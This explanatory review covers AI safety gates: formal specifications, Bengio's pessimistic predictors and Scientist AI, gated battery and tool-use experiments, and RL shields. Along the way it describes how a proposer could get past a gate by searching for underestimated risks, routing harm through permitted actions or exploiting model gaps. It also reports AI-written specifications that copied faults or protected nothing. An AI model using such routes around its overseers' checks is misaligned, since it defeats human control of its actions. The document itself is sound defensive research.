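This answer deliberately leaves some specification gaps open. The gate could still pass the schedule that disconnects the rural district, because an unfair power cut isn't a catastrophe. Whether that is tolerable depends on how well other institutions, such as regulators, courts and elections, protect the district and whether they can keep up with the AI's plans.

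In 2022, davidad stated the underlying assumption as the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) It concerns features of a finite course of events in the world model, each of which takes a value of zero or below. The hypothesis is that some set of such features meets three conditions:

1. People can understand the features.
2. If all of them stay near zero, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe.
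3. Existing or attainable technology can very probably hold them at zero.

The specification must rule out more than "Don't kill everyone", which permits almost any other disaster, but it can't be a full account of human values, which nobody can write down. davidad's optimism came largely from mathematical work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on "boundaries", such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A rule against crossing people's boundaries would cover violence and pandemics without a theory of the good life. But the rule would also stop the AI from curing cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

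davidad compares this to protecting someone's hearing. A listener doesn't need any theory of music to stay safe, as long as the sound remains below 80 decibels. The comparison works because loud sound damages the ear through one well-understood mechanism, and a meter can measure it. The limit covers every piece of music, including pieces nobody has written yet. Many of a gate's useful specifications could have this form, such as a maximum voltage or a maximum dose.

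An 80-decibel limit can protect a listener's hearing, but it doesn't stop a quiet voice from talking them into handing over their savings. The analogy therefore assumes that people already know every route to the harm and can limit each one. That is nearly true for hearing loss, but it is the point in dispute for the end of civilisation.

One commenter on davidad's list raised the case of an AI whose arguments leave humanity "effectively insane". The commenter doubted that anyone could specify this outcome without first specifying human values, because the specification would have to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. davidad replied that the penalty for divergence and the undetermined model of human decisions would steer the search away from propaganda. If someone replaced that model with a detailed account of how nervous systems respond to language, the resulting policy would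 probably try to persuade people, which davidad classed as misuse. Better predictions can therefore make a specification less safe, because the protection depends on the model leaving people's reactions undetermined, and a model that predicted them exactly would remove it.

davidad relies on the shutdown timer described earlier to address harm beyond the horizon. This works if the specification is good enough to keep most people alive and of sound mind until the timer runs out, and if the damage is still reversible then.

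Even a small permitted risk can add up over many deployments. davidad would give the system no extra credit for safety above a probability such as 98%, so that it has no reason to keep seeking power to raise that probability. If each deployment carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 independent deployments would be about 51%. A higher cap would slow this accumulation but give the system more reason to seek power. These figures are only illustrative, and the real risk may be far below the permitted one, but designers would have to weigh both dangers when choosing the cap.

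### How designers hope to find the holes

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. For example, a specification could forbid any power cut to any home. This rules out the unfair treatment of the rural district without defining fairness, but it also rules out a brief planned cut that would save the whole grid. Such a predicate works well when a known mechanism connects it to the harm. However, people judge whether it is sufficient outside the formal system, and the gate cannot check their judgement.

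They also suggest requiring a plan to pass several specifications, so that a harmful plan gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful plans and each of three specifications misses 100. If the misses are unrelated, only about one harmful plan passes all three. If the people who write the specifications share a blind spot, all three may miss the same 100. The method depends on having writers with different concerns. A resident of the rural district would probably think of power cuts, whereas a second engineer from the control room might not.

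In davidad's plan, people check the specification and the concepts in the world model rather than the AI's plans, on the argument that requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. They would also look at simulated consequences to find safety properties missing from the specification. This should work for visible harms, such as a dark village, but less well for consequences that auditors can't interpret or that the simulation presents only as numbers.

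One reader of the 2022 proposal objected that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad pointed to the law as a precedent, since societies have reduced serious harms by writing increasingly formal rules. But courts can interpret laws in unforeseen cases, whereas a gate applies the formula as written.

Automated search can help the auditors. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems criticise specifications and produce cases on which two candidates disagree. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a similar tool that looks for weak software specifications. It alters a program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and runs them to see what changes. The paper also reports that an earlier tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass. A grid operator could likewise alter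 a good schedule and examine the versions that the gate still certifies. But the search can find only that two certified schedules differ. Somebody has to recognise that one of them is harmful, and the search has to reach the dangerous schedules before a stronger proposer does.

### How good are the specifications that AI systems write?

The designers expect AI systems to draft much of the formal material, so the quality of those drafts matters. Computer programs are a relatively easy test of that quality. A small function has exact inputs and outputs, so it needs almost no world model, and most failures to capture the intended meaning are gaps in the specification.

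*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can authoritatively judge whether a specification captures what they intended. Researchers therefore use tests as a substitute, checking that the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. A specification that rejects correct outputs is too strict, but the only consequence is that programs are refused. If it accepts wrong outputs, it is too weak, and a verifier can certify a faulty program.

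In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it does not require the result to include *all* the common elements. Automated tests found this and two other mislabelled specifications, along with two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had also missed. The sample is small, but auditors would have to check the same kind of short formal text.

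People do better with concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that shows users inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asks which output they want. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. This supports the plan to show auditors cases where specifications differ, at least for tasks where a person can recognise the right answer.

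**Empty specifications.** The weakest specification requires nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a method from 2025 to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a benchmark of 164 small problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the output must be. For these programs, the verifier checked things like whether the program would finish, but not whether it did the task. On two harder benchmarks, about 90% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

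The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, so the result is better evidence of the limits of verification rates than of the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every certificate to refer to a separate specification. Among its fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faults in the translation between languages or in the tests could explain some failures.

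They then applied the stricter standard of *VeriContest* (2026) to 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed the tests. The standard requires input conditions that are neither weaker nor stronger than a reference version, and a postcondition that accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs, or 41%, met it. Many of the others were probably correct programs whose certificates guaranteed too little or too much.

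Systems trained to write specifications seem to rarely write trivial ones. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small model trained this way. In 52% the specification was too weak, in 44% the verifier couldn't prove the program, and in only 3.5% the specification was trivial.

A weak specification leaves out part of the requirement, but an AI can also copy the fault that the specification was supposed to catch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, built a set of 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three AI models each program together with the written requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct. A faithful specification of a wrong program should make verification fail. The results for the wrong programs were:

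| Model | Faithful specification | Fault accepted because the specification copied it | Fault accepted because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Most of the remaining specifications contained invalid syntax, failed for the wrong reason or were impossible to classify. The unclassifiable ones made up 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, so its true rate of faithful specifications may be higher. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

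The copying is the more relevant result for a gate, because it suggests that an AI should write the safety specification before it sees the plan. Otherwise, the specification may come to fit the plan. But when the models saw only the requirement and the program's interface, the verifier could prove just 9% of the correct programs against their specifications, compared with 18% when the models also saw the code. This was partly because the models also had to supply hints for the proof. A gate could leave those hints to the proposer and keep the specification separate.

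*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested six models on 164 problems. The method tries to prove that each specification accepts known correct outputs, then looks for wrong outputs that it also accepts. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems. This is a lower bound, because the prover may fail on a correct specification. When human experts wrote the specifications, the proofs for correct outputs succeeded on only 30% of the problems.

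Every AI-written specification that passed those proofs also passed the check on wrong outputs, and the most common failure was invalid syntax, not a misunderstanding of the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that simple problems leave little room for a specification to be too weak. The check was also fairly light, with only ten wrong outputs per problem and an AI model as the first judge.

Harder tests do reveal weaknesses in specifications written by AI. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 tasks from the programming contest site Codeforces and let them revise their work with a verifier's feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every hidden test on 77.8% of the tasks. Two other leading models scored 57.8% and 51.1%, and three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The hidden tests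 included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% when the tests checked only that a specification accepted valid inputs and outputs, but 58% when they also checked that it rejected invalid ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the same model could write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When they asked it to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 (26%) that the tests had shown to be wrong. The tests caught these errors because contestants had already produced a large collection of attacks. The builders of a grid gate would have to create such a collection themselves, from a much less complete statement of what the grid's users want.

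## Can an estimated probability of harm replace a proof?

A gate doesn't need a hand-built world model or a formal specification if a trained predictor can estimate how likely each action is to cause harm. The gate then refuses any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Yoshua Bengio leads this branch of research. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper he co-wrote, allows for this approach in its definition but ranks an estimate below a proved limit on its scale of verifiers.

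An estimated probability of harm can be too low if it rests on the wrong theory of the world. To address this, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* acting on a pessimistic theory among those that fit the data. Developers don't have to write down a safety constraint, but they need a source of data about harm, and the paper leaves the design of that source to future work.

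### Acting on a pessimistic theory

A theory here assigns a probability to each observation the system might make, and to harm after each possible action. Each theory starts with a prior weight reflecting its plausibility before any data arrive. After each observation, the system multiplies every theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. The resulting weights are called the posterior.

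Suppose the scheduling AI wants to run an old transformer above its rated load for an hour, and three theories fit the operator's records:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk of a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| Its insulation is worn | 25% | 1% |
| Its cooling is blocked | 5% | 20% |

The weighted average risk is 1.3%, so a gate with a 2% threshold would approve the action. But if the cooling is blocked, the true risk is ten times the threshold.

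Bengio and colleagues offer two rules that are more cautious. The first multiplies each theory's weight by the risk of harm under that theory, then uses the risk from the theory with the highest product. In this example, the blocked-cooling theory has the highest product (5% × 20% = 1%), so the gate uses a risk of 20% and blocks the action.

If the observations are independent draws from a process that doesn't change, this rule is guaranteed never to underestimate the risk once the gate has enough data. The true theory eventually outweighs every other, and from then on a rival can have the highest product only if its risk is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and data from a working grid aren't independent, because each schedule affects what happens next.

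The second rule allows for dependent data. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. The gate then uses the highest risk among the remaining theories. With α at 2%, all three theories remain and the gate rejects the action. With α at 10%, the blocked-cooling theory drops out and the highest remaining risk is 1%, which is lower than the plain average, so the rule is cautious only if α is small.

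Suppose the true theory has prior weight p, and the operator accepts a probability δ that the guarantee fails. The theorem shows that if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out and the gate never underestimates the risk of any action. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the energy reserve certificate does. When the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its weight doesn't rise on average, so the probability that misleading evidence ever pushes its weight below δp is at most δ.

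The theories that remain form a credal set, as in a proof-based gate, but here the set changes as evidence comes in.

### The true theory must have prior weight

The guarantee is empty if p is zero. For example, if every theory assumes that the transformer's connectors are reliable, and a connector is about to fail, pessimism across the theories won't reveal the danger. A proof-based gate can have the same model gap. Bengio and colleagues show that learning can also break down when p is zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories given any weight say that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The weights never settle, because chance runs of heads or tails repeatedly bring each theory arbitrarily close to certainty.

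The operator can include more theories to make it more likely that the true one is among them, but each theory then starts with less weight. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million. The gate then has to keep theories that the evidence has almost ruled out, and a single theory that predicts that harm is likely can block an action. The paper lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

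Pessimism helps when the meaning of harm is uncertain, as with the earlier schedule that lowered hospital admissions by switching off phone masts. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, so a gate with a small enough α probably keeps both. It would then block the plan to switch off the masts, because the first theory predicts injuries. The gate has to block the first such plan, because once the records are wrong, they count as evidence for the wrong theory.

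### A bandit that explodes

The paper tests these rules in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add to the payoff. There are 1,024 (2^10) possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. Payoffs also vary at random. If a payoff exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends, so high payoffs and harm go together, as they might when profit conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 actions, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

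Bengio and colleagues compared four gates:

- **A gate that knew the hidden list** almost eliminated explosions at strict thresholds. At a 10% threshold explosions were common, which is unsurprising, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one.
- **A gate that used the average risk** had no explosions at strict thresholds and many at looser ones. It generally earned less than the gate that knew the list.
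- **The second cautious rule** depended heavily on α. Near 0 it refused almost everything, and near 1 it refused very little and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- **The first cautious rule**, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the second rule with a low α.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and any α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. Only a narrow range of α seems to give a guarantee without making the gate refuse nearly everything.

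A further test measured how often the second rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true risk was 50% and α was large, the estimate was usually too low. The agent in this test also chose its actions at random, so the overall success rate doesn't apply to a proposer that prefers high payoffs.

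### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Nobody can calculate exact weights for every theory of the world. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would use a trained neural network to approximate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The network, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

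Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, a program rewrites the training text so that most sentences record who made a claim. This trains the Predictor to explain why people say things more than to imitate them. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. It can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but no training signal favours one effect over another.

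A separate program, the scaffold, can take proposals from an untrusted agent and query the Predictor about the harm each would cause. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold would obtain estimates of the benefits, harms and uncertainty and compare them with set thresholds before allowing the installation.

The scaffold can check the Predictor's own answers in the same way. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

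The 2026 paper's rule compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the log-odds rise by a set amount. With that amount set at 0.5, the system would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% (a log-odds rise of 0.69) but release one that raises it from 50% to 60% (a rise of 0.41). Designers might therefore also want a limit on the absolute risk. The rule also assumes that giving no answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious default action instead, which a backup policy provides.

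Small increases can also add up, as they do across successive certificates. If fifty releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, a 0.1% risk could grow to 13%. The paper suggests a similar remedy, which is to divide an overall risk budget among the releases.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components.

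The main result of 2026 is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In one experiment that LawZero has published, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect disturbances in their own internal activity. This may bear on whether an AI can tell that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test a guardrail. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

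*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found in tests that giving a model's predictions more influence over an agent's actions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and strict use of the predictions could reduce the number of tasks the agent completed.

### How search finds the low estimates

Estimates can be right on average and still be too low for the actions that pass. Suppose every action of a certain kind has a true risk of 3%, and the gate's threshold is 2%. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so they are unbiased. A single action then has only a 2.3% chance of passing, but a proposer can try many:

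| Different actions tried | Chance that at least one passes | The same, with half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

The actions that pass in the middle column have an average estimated risk of 1.8% and a true risk of 3%. The proposer doesn't need to understand the predictor's errors to get this result, only to keep submitting actions. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but similar actions probably share errors, which would make blind trial and error less effective. However, a proposer that learned which kinds of action have risks the predictor underestimates could submit those directly. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find such loopholes in the risk estimator.

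### Would more computation help?

Averaging four times as many samples halves the errors if they come from random sampling, as in the last column. Lowering the threshold to 1% would block these dangerous actions just as well but also block more safe ones. An action with a true risk of 1.25% would then pass 31% of the time instead of 93%. With either change, a proposer that tries 100,000 of these dangerous actions will probably still get one through.

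Computation can also help by bringing the predictor closer to the exact Bayesian posterior, which corrects for readings that are low by chance. A predictor that had learned that all these actions carry a risk of about 3% would adjust a reading of 1.8% upwards. Searching for low estimates then does no damage, provided that the proposer has no relevant information that the predictor lacks.

A powerful proposer may well have such information. Suppose 1,000 switch settings look identical to the predictor, and ten of them will certainly damage the grid. The predictor gives each setting a 1% risk. If the proposer can tell which settings are harmful, and those are cheaper, it submits a harmful one every time. The 1% estimate is right for a setting chosen at random, but it leaves out the evidence of danger that the proposer's choice provides.

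The accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI has a similar limit. With enough training, confident errors should become very rare among the questions the system receives, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some unusual questions may still produce them. If one question in a million produces a confident error, ordinary users will seldom ask one, but a proposer that searches ten million actions will find about ten on average. The guarantee assumes the predictor becomes accurate on the questions it receives, so with a proposer it would have to cover questions picked because the predictor gets them wrong.

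### Does pessimism survive search?

The bound from 2024 holds for all actions at once, so a proposer can't defeat it by trying more of them. If the true theory is among those the gate keeps, the gate rejects any action that is dangerous under that theory, however the proposer found it. In principle, the bound is as robust against search as a proof.

In practice, the gate has to find the plausible theory under which each action is most likely to cause harm, and this search is difficult when there are a huge number of theories. If the gate misses the theory under which an action is dangerous, the action passes, which benefits the proposer. The protection therefore depends on whether the gate can find dangerous theories as well as the proposer can find actions for which the gate misses them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to find cautious theories quickly, but that network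 would make errors too.

### Does it help if the predictor has no goals?

A predictor with goals of its own might deliberately approve a harmful plan. The main theorem of the 2026 paper shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either number, but they argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards that coordination.

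They illustrate this with a chatbot that gradually does severe psychological harm to 100 users, which requires the predictor to underestimate the risk of 100 replies to each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

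This tiny probability applies to a fixed list of 10,000 errors, but a chatbot that searches can choose which errors to exploit. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally harmful replies at each turn, and the predictor has a 1% chance of underrating each one. The chance that at least one harmful reply passes at every one of the 10,000 turns is then about 65%. The predictor's errors are still independent and unintentional, but the chatbot's search picks out the replies that the predictor underrates.

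The theorem doesn't cover this case. It excludes adversarial questions, uncoordinated honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. A predictor without goals would still remove a serious danger, because it wouldn't deliberately help a deceptive proposer.

### What people have to trust

To trust a proof-based gate, people must assume that the real world is one of those its model allows. To trust a predictor, they must make a similar assumption about its theories, which are much harder to inspect. Scientist AI is meant to state the hypotheses behind an estimate in plain language, though Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in words. However, Scientist AI can consider far more possibilities than engineers could write down, including several meanings of "harm".

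The biggest difference is that, instead of a short proof checker, people have to trust a large neural network, its training data, the program that rewrote those data, and the training process. An error in any of them may lower the estimated probability of harm without leaving a visible flaw.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but predicting the harm from an action may take as much knowledge as devising the action. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* therefore raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as intelligent. One possible answer is that an agent can do work a predictor can't, but the operator would still need a predictor that keeps pace with each new agent.

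An operator could require proofs for voltages and line loads, and rely on estimates for harms that nobody can formalise. The proofs would still hold if the proposer had learned to fool the predictor, but the other harms would have no such protection.

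## What has happened when AI proposers were put behind a gate?

AI systems behind a gate rarely break the gate's rule, and in some experiments they never do. This is good evidence that a gate can enforce its rule, but a proposer would also obey the rule if the gate had only redirected its search. To test for redirection, an experiment must also measure something the rule doesn't cover, such as cost, and check whether the proposer makes it worse.

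### A gate for battery schedules

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* describes an experiment close to the grid example. Every hour for a day, a proposer decides how much a battery should charge or discharge to help meet household demand. A trusted solver could make every decision safely, but it is slow. The gate therefore hands as many decisions as it can to a faster, untrusted proposer:

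1. The proposer suggests actions for the next four hours.
2. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first one that would break a limit on the battery or the grid connection.
3. A cost guard shortens the remaining sequence if it is safe but wasteful.
4. The gate runs the longest opening part, or prefix, that passes both checks. If nothing passes, the solver chooses the next action.

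The cost guard uses an estimate of what the rest of the day would cost under the solver. Suppose that estimate is £100 and the operator tolerates an extra 8%, so the limit is £108. A prefix that costs £30 passes if the estimated cost of the remaining time is £75, because the total is £105. If the remaining time would cost £85, the total is £115, and the guard tries a shorter prefix.

People have to trust three parts of this system:

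- **The verifier**, including its simulation of the battery.
- **The solver**, which must be able to find a safe action in every state the system can reach.
- **The cost guard**, though only to limit costs. If its estimates are wrong, the plan may be expensive but not unsafe.

The researchers tried six language models as proposers, without any special training, on the same 50 simulated days:

| Proposer | Days with a violation, no gate | Extra cost, no gate | Days with a violation, with gate | Extra cost, with gate |
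|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | not comparable | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | not comparable | 0% | 3.2% |

The extra cost is relative to using the solver for every decision. The gate stopped all violations by the two largest Gemma models. The other four models never broke a limit even without the gate, so their improvement came entirely from the cost guard.

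A further test shows that the safety check does little for anything outside its rule. The researchers switched off the cost guard and had a simple forecasting program propose the actions. There were no violations, but the plans cost 44.5% more than the solver's. With the guard on, the extra cost fell to 0.6%, and a stricter version cut it to 0.02%. These reductions required more work from the solver. The ordinary guard avoided 60% of the solver's calculations, while the stricter one avoided only 37%.

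The researchers also built attackers that knew exactly how the gate worked. One tried to break the limits. It succeeded in every run without the gate and in none with it, because the gate passed every decision to the solver. Other attackers stayed within the limits and tried to raise the cost. These come closest to testing redirection, because the safety check had blocked one way to do damage and the attackers were searching for another.

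The results were mixed. On the battery problem, where the gate's check was exact, a neural network trained for the attack raised costs by 57% without the gate but by only 1.4% with it. On a larger problem, which involved choosing the power stations to run over 48 periods, an attacker with no restriction on the costs it imposed got sequences accepted that exceeded the nominal cost budget, though they broke no physical limit. This was probably because the gate relied on a learned estimate of future costs that the attacker had access to.

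Even so, the researchers gave these attackers the goal of wasting money. An ordinary cost-cutting proposer wouldn't have that goal, and might do damage in a way nobody thought to measure. The main experiments also had no model gap, because the verifier's simulation matched the simulated battery exactly. When the researchers added random errors to the verifier's predictions, the gate used the solver more often and still allowed no violations. Random errors are a fairly gentle test, though, because a wrong cable record is wrong in the same direction every time, and a proposer can learn to rely on that.

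A better proposer made the system faster without making it less safe. As the researchers raised the quality of the proposals from random to nearly as good as the solver's, the share of solver calculations avoided rose from 24% to 90%. On the power-station problem, Qwen3-8B's proposals made runs almost three times as fast on average but raised costs by 2.1%. On 18 days from a season outside its training data, another proposer's solutions cost 13.7% less on average than the solver's, and were cheaper on 15 of those days. A gate like this evidently leaves considerable room for optimization, some of it useful.

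### A gate around an agent's tools

*Containment Verification* gates single actions instead of plans. Its gate is part of PocketFlow, a small software framework that lets a language model act as an agent. The agent can make only four types of request. The policy lets it read files only inside its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps.

The proof makes no assumptions about which requests the AI will send. It first shows that a simplified model of the gate obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests. It then matches each step of the detailed program to a step of the simplified model that responds to the same request, so the program can't break the policy either. The program-verification tool Dafny checked both stages and compiled the result into Python.

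People don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust:

- the policy
- the definitions that link the simplified model to the detailed program
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into one of the four types of request
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world

The guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption. It doesn't cover a flaw in the operating system or a direct network connection that somebody forgot to remove, so the paper recommends an ordinary sandbox underneath the gate.

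This experiment did not test redirection. The researchers fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden requests, and only the permitted ones took effect, but no AI was pursuing a goal that the policy obstructed. An agent with such a goal could still look for ways to cause harm through permitted actions. If the approved list includes an email program and the policy doesn't restrict its use, the agent can send any message. The researchers exclude deception and manipulation from the guarantee, and warn that a gate which permits a general command line guarantees almost nothing beyond that.

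Two Claude models helped build the gate by writing the formal specification and the proof for two small agent programs. The researchers ran the process twice for each program, once with the code hidden from the model while it wrote the safety property and once with the code visible. Three automatic checks for bad specifications then tested whether the text was valid Dafny, whether a gutted version of the proof would fail, and whether a version with a planted mistake would fail.

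One specification passed all three checks but protected nothing. The second program performed an action for which the researchers' template had no matching entry. The model that could see the code identified the mismatch and left the nearest entry blank. Its safety rule restricted everything recorded in that entry, so the rule was true only because the entry was empty. The model that couldn't see the code used the entry under a different name, and its rule did restrict the action. Two programs are a tiny sample, but the result fits earlier evidence that an AI writes a more demanding specification when it hasn't seen what it is supposed to constrain.

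### Shields: refused actions are never tried

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. Without a gate, it learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. A shield is a gate used during training. At every step, it calculates the risk of each available action and removes those above a threshold, so the agent chooses only among the rest.

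The approach dates from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. They built their shield from a specification in formal logic, and it corrected an action only if the action would break that specification. For early shields of this type, people had to supply the part of the world model that mattered for safety, and the guarantees held as long as that part was right.

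*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding with an agent that has to cross a slippery grid to reach a goal without sliding into lava. The software builds a model of the grid and calculates the risk of every action in every position. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shield in effect keeps the agent a certain distance from the lava. Shielded agents soon earned high rewards and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

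This demonstrates enforcement, since the researchers counted the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent. If the shortest permitted route damaged something other than the agent, and neither the model nor the reward accounted for that damage, a shielded agent would learn to take that route.

Unlike a gate on finished plans, shielding keeps the agent from learning that a refused action is harmful, because the agent never tries it. If an operator later removes the shield, the agent may walk straight towards the lava, unless its training also included a penalty for approaching it.

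### What if the shield's model is wrong?

Most real systems don't come with an exact model, so researchers have tried to learn a model from data. The simplest method estimates each action's risk as its observed failure rate. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions that each have a true failure rate of 5%, and the shield has data from 20 past trials of each. About 36 of the actions will show no failures, just by luck. A shield with a 2% threshold permits only those 36. The agent then repeats whichever of them earns the most, with a true failure rate of 5%, well over the 2% limit.

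A more cautious shield uses the highest risk that the data make plausible. After 20 trials without a failure, a 95% upper limit on the risk is still about 14%, so the shield refuses all 100 actions. Bringing the limit for one action below 2% takes 149 failure-free trials. For the limits to hold for all 100 actions at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction for the number of actions raises this to 377 trials each. The guarantee then still holds when the agent searches for the most favourable estimate.

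*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this cautious approach to whole systems. It learns a credal set from data and permits only behaviour that is safe throughout the set. With high confidence, the agent then stays safe during and after learning, and it can approach the best achievable reward as the data improve. In the paper's experiments, leading shields that used single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement. These violations are an example of a model gap in practice, although the agents were optimizing ordinary rewards and weren't trying to exploit the shield.

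Learned shields can still do well on average. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shields that updated their models during training with shields that had the true model from the start. The researchers tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. In most of the simulated environments, the two kinds of shield led to about the same number of violations.

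In the same experiments, agents adapted to the gate itself. The first update usually changed the shield so much that the agent was, in effect, in a different environment. Its rewards fell at first, then recovered as it kept learning within the new shield's limits. The researchers measured violations of the shield's own requirement, so the experiments don't show whether this adaptation caused any other harm.

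Repeated updates give learned shields some protection against exploitation. If the shield wrongly permits a high-reward action with a 5% failure rate, the agent will keep taking it and will see a failure after 20 attempts on average. The next update can then block the action. Each such correction requires at least one failure, which is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a national grid. Wrongly blocking a safe action is harder to correct, because the agent never produces the data that would show the action is safe.

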